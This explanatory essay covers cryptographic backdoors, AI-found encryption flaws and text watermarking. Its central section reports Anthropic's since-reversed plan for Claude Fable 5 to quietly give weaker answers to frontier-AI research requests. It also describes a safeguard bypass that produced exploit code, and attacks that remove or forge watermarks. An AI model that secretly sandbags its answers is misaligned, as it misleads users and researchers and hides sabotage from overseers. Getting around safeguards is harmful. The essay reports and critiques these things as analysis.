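The unidentified intruders had very little to build because the generator already had a place for a backdoor. They only had to replace one number, Q, with another that looked equally random. Juniper shipped the altered code to customers for about three years. Even if the NSA designed Dual_EC_DRBG so that only the NSA could exploit it, that protection lasted only as long as nobody else could change Q.

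### The unexplained curve seeds

After 2013 many people looked again at other numbers that the NSA had supplied. The most important were the seeds of the NIST elliptic curves, which NIST had published in 2000. Websites use these curves, especially one called P-256, to prove their identity to browsers. P-256 consists of the points that satisfy

y² = x³ − 3x + b

where all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. The number b comes from running a 160-bit seed through a hash function. As Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts, the NSA provided the seeds with no explanation.

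The hash prevents a designer from choosing b directly, but it doesn't prevent the designer from trying a great many seeds. If the NSA knew of a secret weakness that affected one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds and published one that worked, and that seed would have looked like any other. (Researchers worry about the billions of unexplained numbers in a trained AI model for a similar reason.)

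Suspicion of the NSA was much older than the curves. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015), recall that when NIST proposed an NSA-designed signature method in the early 1990s, supporters of the rival RSA system claimed that the NSA's method had a back door. In the 1970s, IBM and the NSA would not explain the tables of numbers inside a cipher called DES, and many people suspected a trap. But around 1990, academics discovered a powerful attack that the designers had already known about and kept secret, and found that the tables resisted it unusually well.

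According to the usual story, Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made the curve seeds in 1997 by hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgot the exact words. People tried many variations without success. Solinas died in 2023, and later that year Valsorda offered a bounty for the original wording.

*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude in October 2026 without mentioning the joke. Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. According to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), Claude guessed that the seeds came from one of the simple random number generators supplied with the C programming language in the 1990s, and wrote a program to look for traces of those generators. In some seeds for a less common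 type of curve, the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero, which had a 1 in 5,810 chance of happening randomly. A standard generator that returns only 31 bits at a time would produce that pattern.

This generator keeps a 48-bit number as its state. At each step it multiplies the state by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the last 48 bits. The seeds for P-256 and its relatives contain only part of each state, so Claude used a standard algebraic method to recover the rest. Because each step is reversible, Claude could then run the generator backwards until it reached a state of the kind the software starts from. That starting state contains a number the programmer supplies. For all ten seeds of this type, the number was a clock reading between May 1997 and April 1998, in seconds since 1970.

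The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The generator has only 2^48 possible states, but there are 2^160 possible seeds, so a seed made some other way would have about one chance in 2^112 of being one the generator could produce.

Anyone can check the result. Valsorda (2026) did so in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, using his own code in another programming language. He started the generator with the clock reading for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, took 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed, and tested whether each one gave a valid curve. The 1,842nd candidate was the published seed of P-256. The other clock readings likewise gave the other published seeds. The bounty tripled to $36,864 because Anthropic's team donated it to charity.

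The discovery greatly reduces the room for cheating but doesn't eliminate it, because an NSA employee could still have tried different clock readings. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and Valsorda also allows for a free choice among the first 16 suitable candidates after each reading. That gives about a billion possible seeds, or 2^30. A technique that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017 for targeting a hypothetical class of weak curves needed 2^70 seeds, about a trillion times as many.

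The NSA could still have found a curve with a secret weakness if one in a billion curves had it. But Koblitz and Menezes had already argued that outside researchers were unlikely to have missed for so long a weakness the NSA could exploit, and they did not yet know how few choices the agency had.

The program skipped about half of the valid candidates, including the 876th in the P-256 run, and nobody knows why. Valsorda suspects a bug or some other use of the same generator. According to Owen, one seed for the less common curves and most of the curves' starting points also remain unexplained.

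### Constants that outsiders can check

The NSA could have prevented most of the suspicion by publishing the clock readings and a page of code in 2000. Some cryptographers suggested at the time using the digits of pi, which nobody could have chosen to fit a secret weakness. In 2005 Brainpool, a German-led working group, published curves with seeds from pi and e, along with the procedure for turning the seeds into curves, so anyone could repeat it and get the same numbers.

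Designers call such constants "nothing up my sleeve" numbers, but even these leave some choice. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) considers a dishonest authority that may pick any curve the public will accept. A designer can use pi, e or the cosine of 1, choose one of several respectable hash functions, and write the digits in different ways. Each choice is easy to defend, and together they give many possible curves. The paper demonstrates this by using a plausible public procedure to produce a curve whose constants contain the string BADA55.

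The public procedure is still a considerable improvement, because outsiders can at least estimate how many alternatives the designer had, which they could not do for Dual_EC_DRBG. To remove the remaining doubt, a designer could have several rival organisations publish commitments to random numbers, then have them all reveal the numbers, and hash these together to produce the seed. No single organisation could then steer the seed, provided that at least one of the others was honest and nobody could drop out after seeing the other numbers.

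However, checking where a constant came from rules out only a planted weakness. In October 2026, Valsorda preferred the NIST curves to their best-known rival. By December, he doubted all 256-bit curves because of the NSA's advisory.

### The dispute over AI-found weaknesses

The NSA issued that advisory after Anthropic and OpenAI told the government what they had found. The dispute that followed was over whether to keep an attack secret, rather than a design.

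The labs' own practice already supported both sides of that question. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November Anthropic also published research on lattices, the mathematics behind much post-quantum cryptography. The December findings did concern cryptography in use, and the companies withheld them.

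Anthropic and OpenAI say in their joint statement of 5 December that they have withheld their methods, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They will not reveal exactly when they made the discoveries, and they consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

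The case for this kind of secrecy is better than the case for Clipper's. Defenders can switch to post-quantum cryptography without knowing how the attack works, so in Swire's terms publishing the method now would help attackers a lot and defenders only a little. But the companies have also withheld the names of the affected algorithms. A hospital that can replace only some of its systems next year could use those names to decide which to replace first. The official warnings were little help with this. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" on the same day that it and two other agencies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

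In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure, especially when people need time to assess a weakness and protect their systems, but she objects to slowing down the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less sure of what is safe. She also does not think that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, others will find the same weaknesses, and the value of secrecy depends on how quickly people change their systems in the meantime. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

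The NSA may have wanted more than careful disclosure. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises a *New York Times* report that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes delays them, "like a secret regulatory regime". He nevertheless thinks the government handled the encryption findings well. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that the agency has since disputed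 the reports of a pause.

Outsiders can't settle this or check the findings from what the companies and the NSA have published. The companies could make a later check possible by publishing a cryptographic commitment to their research papers now, but it would show only that the papers existed when the commitment was published.

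## Claude Fable 5's invisible limits on AI research

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable AI model available to the public. It also disclosed that Fable would deliberately give worse answers to some requests about AI development, and that users would not find out when this happened. Researchers objected within hours. By the next evening Anthropic had kept the restriction on these requests but made it visible. The company also explained publicly why it had first preferred a hidden restriction.

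### What Anthropic announced and withdrew

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. Fable has extra safeguards, and most of them work openly. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor the conversation for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which is the training of another model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that less than 5% of sessions trigger a safeguard.

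Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models is a 319-page document of test results and safety measures. On page 13 of the original version, Anthropic described a different treatment for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Fable would still answer these requests, but less well than it could, and the change would "not be visible to the user". Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, copied out the passage, which gave three examples of how this might work:

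- Prompt modification, in which software rewrites the user's request or adds instructions to it before the model reads it.
- Steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that the operator adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which engineers train a small set of extra weights, leave the rest of the model alone and switch the extra weights on when they want them.

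Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Within those organisations, it would affect a much larger share of requests. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, the affected ones would have received weakened responses to at least 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send much more traffic than average, which would lower the share, but even at 30 times the average it would be about 1%.

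Anyone who read page 13 knew that the limit existed, but a user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the limit had caused it.

Anthropic reversed the policy on Wednesday 10 June. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests about frontier development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, like other flagged requests, and developers using Fable through its API would get a reason for each refusal.

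On 11 June Anthropic rewrote the passage in the system card. The card's changelog records the change, but the new text omits the original wording, which is now easiest to find in excerpts that critics copied during the first two days. A transparency log would have kept both versions.

### The argument for an invisible limit

Anthropic set out its reasoning in a post for developers, which Willison reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). The argument has four steps:

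1. Users can probe a visible safeguard.
2. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time.
3. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, so it catches very few harmless requests.
4. Anthropic wanted to release Fable quickly without inconveniencing many users, so it made the safeguard invisible.

The first step is sound, because a visible downgrade tells people exactly which requests the classifier catches, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This invites the repeated probing that Swire warned about. Mowshowitz quotes two users who said, perhaps jokingly, that they were already choosing their words to get ordinary research past the filter.

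A silent limit gives no such signal, but the companies Anthropic had in mind were unusually well placed to spot weakened answers because they could test Fable's code against another model's. They could also read about the limit on page 13. Hiding the limit would probably have slowed these companies without stopping them, and would probably have worked best against people who couldn't make that comparison, such as a student with one subscription.

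The second step is true of a filter that is both robust and precise, but a crude filter can be robust much sooner. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones, a zone it calls the safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the edge of the filter then reaches only harmless material, and would need a much better trick to reach anything dangerous. A wide margin makes up for an imprecise classifier but produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that the filter blocks.

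On the day of the release, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic wasn't using a classifier to downgrade AI research requests too. Anthropic announced one a day later, after the backlash, and warned that keeping it robust would mean more false positives for a while. So it could have launched on time with a visible safeguard instead of a hidden one, though the false positives would have annoyed more users.

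Nobody could properly test the third step. The 0.03% figure was an estimate of all affected traffic and didn't measure how much of it was harmless. Companies usually learn about false positives when users complain, and users can't complain about a downgrade they don't know about. Once the safeguard was visible, Anthropic asked people to report mistaken flags through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form, and said it would use the reports to tune the classifiers. The hidden version might well have had fewer false positives, but Anthropic would have lost one of its main ways of finding them.

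### Degraded answers and open refusals

A wrongly weakened answer can also do more damage than a wrong refusal. Suppose a doctoral student asks Fable to speed up a small training run, and the classifier wrongly flags her as a competitor. If Fable refuses, she loses a few minutes and tries another model, but if it gives her mediocre code that looks like its best effort, she may decide that her method doesn't work, and perhaps publish that conclusion.

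Timothy Lee reports in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (Understanding AI) that critics worried about the limit's effect on this kind of work, including academic benchmarking. An academic who measured how much Fable could speed up AI research without knowing the limit was active would have recorded too low a score. Governments might then have underestimated how quickly such models could improve their successors, which is one of the dangers Anthropic says it is worried about.

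The hidden limit was also a problem for users who never triggered it, because they couldn't know that they hadn't. Mowshowitz illustrates this with rough numbers. At Anthropic's estimated rate of 0.03%, a hidden limit would weaken 300 answers in a million. A visible limit ten times as broad would send 3,000 requests to Opus 4.8, which is still a good model, and everyone would know which ones. But if the hidden limit made users suspicious of 3% of their requests, they would have 30,000 answers they didn't fully trust. The 3% is only a supposition, but Mowshowitz saw many people confidently claim that the true rate must be much higher than Anthropic's estimate, and users had no way to check.

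Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the best model in the world with his own work. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". He thought the visible limits on biology and cybersecurity could be frustrating, but that Anthropic was within its rights to impose them and did so consistently. He praised the quick reversal but said it did not fully repair the broken trust.

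The word "misaligned" normally describes a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, whereas Fable would have been doing what Anthropic wanted. But an outside researcher who caught Fable writing poor training code in June could not have known whether this was company policy or a model misbehaving. In the same system card, Anthropic assessed the risk that its models might undermine research at other AI developers of their own accord. A policy of silent degradation makes it easier to mistake such sabotage for intended behavior.

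Making a model worse at only one thing is also hard. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and produced what looked like distress. The company tracked signs of distress during development and found no increase in the version it launched. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5 about the safeguards, the model's answers expressed concerns and a preference for the visible version.

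Mowshowitz partly defends hidden limits. He points out, correctly, that every AI company trains its models to avoid some subjects, often in ways that users can't see and the company itself may not fully understand. This means that no chatbot user gets a complete account of the model's limits. But everyone uses the same trained model, so outside testers can look for subjects it avoids and warn others. Anthropic's limit would have applied only to requests that a private classifier selected, so testers who sent different requests might never have triggered it.

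### Safety or competition

Anthropic said in the system card that it imposed the limit because it was concerned about speeding up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but have weaker safeguards, although it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It added that its terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, and that a technical limit would also restrain those most willing to ignore the terms. After the backlash, a spokesperson said that the safeguards also protect an American and allied lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

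These reasons all support the restriction, but so does Anthropic's interest in not helping its rivals. The company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. According to Mowshowitz, Ball also thought the affair was reviving the coalition against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. If so, a control that Anthropic defended on safety grounds may have made other safety measures harder to pass.

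Willison thought the safety justification sounded rather like science fiction. He disliked the idea of a model corrupting its replies "purely to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals". He welcomed the reversal, but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the restrictions would hold back research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease, much of which now involves building AI models. He thought concentrating these abilities in a few companies would slow science.

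Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep moving and Anthropic's lead would grow. He proposed the opposite rule, in which the laboratory with the top model promises not to use it for frontier AI work but lets everyone else do so. Howard thought the frontier would then stand still by definition, but it would do so only until another laboratory overtook the leader. His rule would also speed up the developers that Anthropic considers less careful, and outsiders would struggle to check whether the leader was keeping its promise. But he had found a gap in Anthropic's case, since a company worried about the overall pace of AI development has as much reason to limit its own research as other people's.

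Mowshowitz defends the restriction itself, whatever Anthropic's mix of motives. He thinks a company may reasonably refuse to let rivals use its best product to build competing models. He also argues that critics were wrong to compare Fable with an unrestricted Mythos, which Anthropic would not have released. In his view, the alternative was Opus 4.8 for every request, instead of for about one in twenty. He suggests that if Anthropic wants to keep competitors out, it can remove them from Fable, ban their accounts or admit only approved customers.

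That defence works for an open restriction, because a customer who is refused can take the work to another company. When the restriction is hidden, the customer unknowingly keeps paying full price for weakened answers and may never find out that a competitor's model would have done better. The conflict of interest is therefore more serious with a hidden restriction, even if the company's motives are the same.

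### What visible safeguards cost

Anthropic's warning about false positives was justified. On the day of the reversal, Lee asked Fable "What is protein?" and the biology filter downgraded him to Opus 4.8. (A day later the same question got a normal answer.)

Anthropic's own tests give a better idea of how much safety refusals disrupt Fable's work. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Fable hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of its attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished the task in those cases.

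| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (fewer safeguards) | 88.0% | 80.3% |
| Fable 5 (all safeguards) | 84.3% | 80% |
| Opus 4.8 (the fallback model) | 82.7% | 69.2% |

The safeguards removed about 70% of the new model's advantage over the old one on Terminal-Bench, but almost none of it on SWE-bench Pro, which consists of repairs and changes to existing software. A broad visible filter may therefore barely affect most users while removing much of what others are paying for.

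The US government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On Friday 12 June, two days after the reversal, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

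The Amazon report concerned the cybersecurity safeguards, which had been visible from the start, so it is not evidence that Anthropic should have kept its limit on AI research hidden. Anthropic also disputes that the bypass revealed anything dangerous. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic says the researchers had only got into the safety margin.

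The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the bypass did end up inconveniencing users, as one would expect from Anthropic's argument for invisible safeguards. But visible notices also help security. Anthropic now invites outside researchers to submit possible bypasses of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, which is much easier when they can see whether a safeguard has acted.

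Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of a bypass. Under the draft, severity would depend on how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily people can find it. The Amazon finding would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, and the government might have had less reason to act so abruptly.

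The false positives have since fallen. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic has also published an account of how its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign, which gives customers a rough idea of the rule. The original argument for invisible limits was partly about timing, and that part looks weaker now because invisibility would have spared some users only a few months of frustration.

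### The limit on AI research since June

The restriction still exists, but Anthropic now gives it less prominence. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, has no section like the one that caused the outcry, and its introduction names only biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted fields. The announcement of the November models, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), also describes strong safeguards in those two fields. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, recommends the model for machine learning research, such as experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what it contributes.

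Developers can find the limit in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a technical guide that covers Fable 5.1 and several other models. One of its refusal categories is "frontier_llm", for requests that could help develop competing AI models. The guide explains this category by citing Anthropic's commercial terms and does not repeat the safety argument from June. It also warns that harmless machine learning work can trigger a refusal.

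Anthropic has another way to discourage probing. It charges for refusals in this category even when the model has produced no output, which it says is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. It charges only in categories where it measured few false positives as of September. This suggests that a visible limit on AI research can be fairly precise, although the measurements are Anthropic's own.

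The charge for a refused request is small. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of words that models read), a refused request of 1,000 tokens costs one cent, and 100,000 such requests cost $1,000. A student would notice that, but a company that trains frontier models would not. Rate limits and account bans are probably a greater obstacle.

Users still have to trust Anthropic's statement that it has removed the silent limit. The company promised in June that they would see a fallback "every time it happens", and each response now names the model that produced it. But the original limit weakened Fable's own answers rather than switching models, so a response weakened that way would still carry Fable's name.

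## Text watermarks that only the key holder can detect

Anthropic also puts an invisible mark in the text that Claude writes, but it announced this one in advance. The mark, called a watermark, is a statistical pattern in word choice that software can recognise. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which Anthropic published on 14 August, explains the method and its limits. Anthropic keeps the key secret, and nobody can test for the pattern properly without it, so anyone who wants to know whether a text carries the mark has to ask Anthropic.

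### How a key chooses words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", the model might give "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, and most readers would accept either.

A watermark changes where the random numbers come from:

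1. The software combines the secret key with the last few words to make a seed, the starting number for a random number generator.
2. The generator gives each plausible next word a score.
3. The software favours words with high scores, but takes the model's probabilities into account so that likely words still appear more often.
4. The chosen word joins the text, which changes the seed for the next choice.

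The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a simple way to do step 3 in 2022. Each word gets a score r between 0 and 1, and the software picks the word with the highest value of

r^(1/p)

where p is the model's probability for that word. If "overcast" scores 0.5 and "grey" scores 0.8, the values are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.32 and 0.8^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.57, so the software writes "grey". After different words the scores would be different, and over many such choices "overcast" would still win about 60% of the time.

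Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text chooses each word by a knockout tournament. The software draws the entrants at random using the model's probabilities, so a word with a 60% probability gets about 60% of the places. The key and the preceding words give each word a 0 or a 1 for every round. A 1 beats a 0, the software breaks ties at random, and the final winner goes into the text. Watermarked text therefore contains more words with 1s than chance would produce.

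Watermarking affects word choices that the software would otherwise have made at random. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a briefing from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports the criticism that this sacrifices precision, because a model ought to choose the word that fits best. When Google served watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini chatbot, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from those for ordinary answers.

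### How a detector finds the pattern

Someone with the key can recompute the scores for any text, without the model or the user's prompt, and see whether the high-scoring words turn up too often. A simplified example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a passage contains 200 keyed choices, and the key favours half of the plausible words each time. A person who wrote the passage without the key would pick a favoured word about 100 times, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.1. If the passage actually contains 130 favoured words, then

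z = (130 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 4.2

which means that the count is 4.2 standard deviations above what chance would produce. Fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would score that high.

Detection depends heavily on length. A passage with only 20 choices and the same share of matches would have 13 matches, and about one in eight unmarked passages of that length has at least that many.

Real scoring is more complicated than counting matches. A SynthID-Text detector has results from many tournament rounds for each word, and some words are better evidence than others, because a word that the model was almost certain to write would have appeared with any key. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) describes a detector that developers train on examples of marked and unmarked text. Anthropic has not published a false-positive rate for its detector in the August article or on its help page.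 If the detector wrongly flagged one honest essay in 1,000, a university that checked 50,000 honest essays would suspect about 50 innocent students.

The watermark also works only where the model has more than one plausible next word to choose from. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the key has no influence. Computer code is harder to watermark than prose because it offers fewer such choices. If Claude only corrects the commas in a student's essay, nearly all the words are still the student's and the detector may find nothing. But if Claude translates the essay, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a full watermark even though all the ideas are the student's.

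A positive result suggests that Claude worked on a text at some point, but not that it was the author. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the passage may be too short, another company's model may have written it, or someone may have rewritten it. The watermark contains nothing about the user, so it can't reveal who asked for the text.

### A public method and a private verdict

This design follows Kerckhoffs's principle much better than a content filter can. Google has published the method and the code, and a forger who knows both still needs the key. But a watermark key is harder to replace than a cipher key. If a thief stole Anthropic's key, the company could mark new text with another one, but nobody could rely on the old key to tell genuine text from forgeries, because the thief could still forge text that appeared to date from before the change.

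Kerckhoffs's officers at both ends of a message shared the key, so each could read what the other had sent. Teachers, editors and judges want to detect a watermark, but only the company that made it has the key. ArentFox Schiff points out that nobody can independently confirm a detection result.

The company may also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic might prefer to say no if a newspaper asked whether Claude wrote a libellous article, but it would want a match if it were suing a rival for training a model on Claude's output. There is no evidence that Anthropic has ever given a false verdict, but outsiders would struggle to prove it if it had. Researchers with access to the detector could estimate its error rate by submitting texts whose origin they already know, but they would still learn little about whether the company had answered honestly about one disputed article.

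Anthropic promised in August that it would soon offer a detection service, and by early December it had opened one, but only as a private preview. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups among those that can apply. Some businesses can also check their own Claude output. The list does not mention individuals, so a university may be able to test an essay while the student it accuses cannot. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

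Swire's model suggests this kind of limited sharing when information would help both attackers and defenders. Companies have been more open with other media. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool that checks images and audio for watermarks from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's free public checker for files such as images instead looks for a content credential, a digitally signed note in the file's metadata that anyone can verify. But a screenshot removes the note, and plain text copied from one page to another has no metadata to hold one.

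### What attackers gain from an open detector

A public detector would let the accused student test the essay, but it would help attackers remove the mark, for example to pass off Claude's work as their own. It would also help others add the mark to text that Claude did not write, perhaps to blame Anthropic for something defamatory.

Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) describe what they call the detection dilemma in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*. Even if the key stays hidden, a detector that returns only yes or no helps an attacker, who can keep changing a text and resubmitting it until the result changes. Choi and colleagues therefore leave detection with the provider in their own design, which marks computer code.

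Researchers had mostly assumed that a public detector would help attackers too much to be worth the risk. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, October 2026), from Meta and the University of Maryland, measured how much it helps them. A small open model answered 1,000 questions, with answers averaging 360 tokens, and the team tried to remove the watermark from those answers. To test forgery, they tried to add the watermark to answers that people had written. The detector allowed one false positive in 1,000. The table gives the attackers' success rates against Meta's TextSeal watermark, which uses Aaronson's method with two keys, when the public detector uses both keys.

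| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no answers | A score for every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the mark by rephrasing | 82.0% | 92.9% | 99.5% |
| Remove it by changing 10% of the words | 6.7% | 8.4% | 97.8% |
| Forge the mark by rephrasing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Forge it by changing 10% of the words | 0.1% | 0.1% | 48.3% |

Keeping the detector secret did little to stop attackers from removing the watermark, since ordinary rephrasing by another model already worked in 82% of cases. Yes-or-no answers from the detector raised this to 93% and let attackers stop sooner, which changed the text slightly less. Secrecy helped much more against forgery. Attackers without access to the detector almost never succeeded, and yes-or-no answers hardly helped them, but word-by-word scores let them forge the watermark on nearly half of the texts.

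So Anthropic could probably offer the public a yes-or-no service without adding much to the risk, especially if it limited the number of queries. But users would still have to trust its answers. To run the test themselves, they would need a key, and anyone with the key can compute a score for every word.

### Publishing half of the key

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise in which the provider uses two keys and publishes one. For each word the model writes, the software picks one of the two keys at random. Anyone can test a text with the public key, while the provider tests it with both.

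An attacker who uses the public key to guide edits to a text can see their effect on the public score, but not on the private one. In the earlier example, the single key raised the number of matches from 100 to 130. With two keys, each would influence about half of the choices, so a genuine text would have about 115 matches with either key. A forger might raise the public count to 150, but the private count would stay near 100. Such a gap is very unlikely in an untampered text.

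The test compares the two scores for each word. In a text that hasn't been tampered with, either score is equally likely to be higher, so swapping them at random should not systematically change the total gap between them. The provider's software makes 50,000 sets of random swaps and counts how often the total gap is as large as the original. If this happens in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 sets, the software flags the text as tampered with.

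The test caught most forgeries by attackers who did not account for it. Milis and colleagues then tried a more careful attacker, who stopped before the gap became too obvious. In the most successful version, the forged text passed the public detector 99.9% of the time, and 44.7% of the forgeries also passed both of the provider's tests. Careful attackers also removed the mark in up to 98.7% of cases by rephrasing the text, compared with 80.7% for attackers with no detector.

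Milis and colleagues describe the added risk as real but bounded. That seems fair for removal, which was already easy, but 44.7% is high for forgery if a forgery could get somebody fired. The public is also more exposed than the provider because only the provider can run the tampering test, so when a text is disputed, outsiders again have to ask the company whether to believe the result. The public test is also weaker on text that nobody has tampered with. In the example, 115 matches out of 200 gives a z of only 2.1, and a reader with the public key would need about 800 choices, four times as much text, to reach 4.2.

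The half-key would be more useful for everyday checks where people have little reason to cheat, such as an email recipient checking whether a person or an AI agent wrote the message. Milis and colleagues expect agents to produce a lot of text that people pass on unaltered. They also got the split to work with a version of SynthID-Text, so a company with a watermark like Claude's could adopt it. The change would apply only to new text, because the model has to use both keys as it writes.

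### Public keys and private proofs

A cryptographer would prefer a watermark that anyone could check but only the provider could make, like a digital signature. But signatures don't survive editing, and people often edit text. Milis and colleagues conclude that no cryptographic scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

*DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tries to get round this by keeping the signature out of the text. The provider picks a short string of bits, typically 32, signs it and lists it in a public registry. A public rule sets many yes-or-no questions about the string, such as whether the third and ninth bits differ. Each word in the text counts as an answer to one of these questions, and the model favours words that give the correct answer. A checker tallies the answers and compares them with the signed strings in the registry. Unmarked text matches any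 given string about half the time, whereas marked text matches its own string noticeably more often, even after some editing.

Fu and colleagues tested the scheme on 30 prompts per configuration. Their detector found the watermark in every unedited watermarked text, in 96.7% to 100% of texts after eight kinds of editing or reuse, and in none of the unmarked texts. These results are promising, but the trial was small, and zero errors in 30 attempts is still compatible with a true error rate of almost 10%.

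The design also has gaps. Anyone who can work out how each word votes can write text that votes for a string already in the registry, because the signature only stops forgers from adding new strings. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that preventing it would take more cryptography. The checker also needs the context in which the model wrote the text, including the prompt, which a teacher with a suspicious essay probably won't have.

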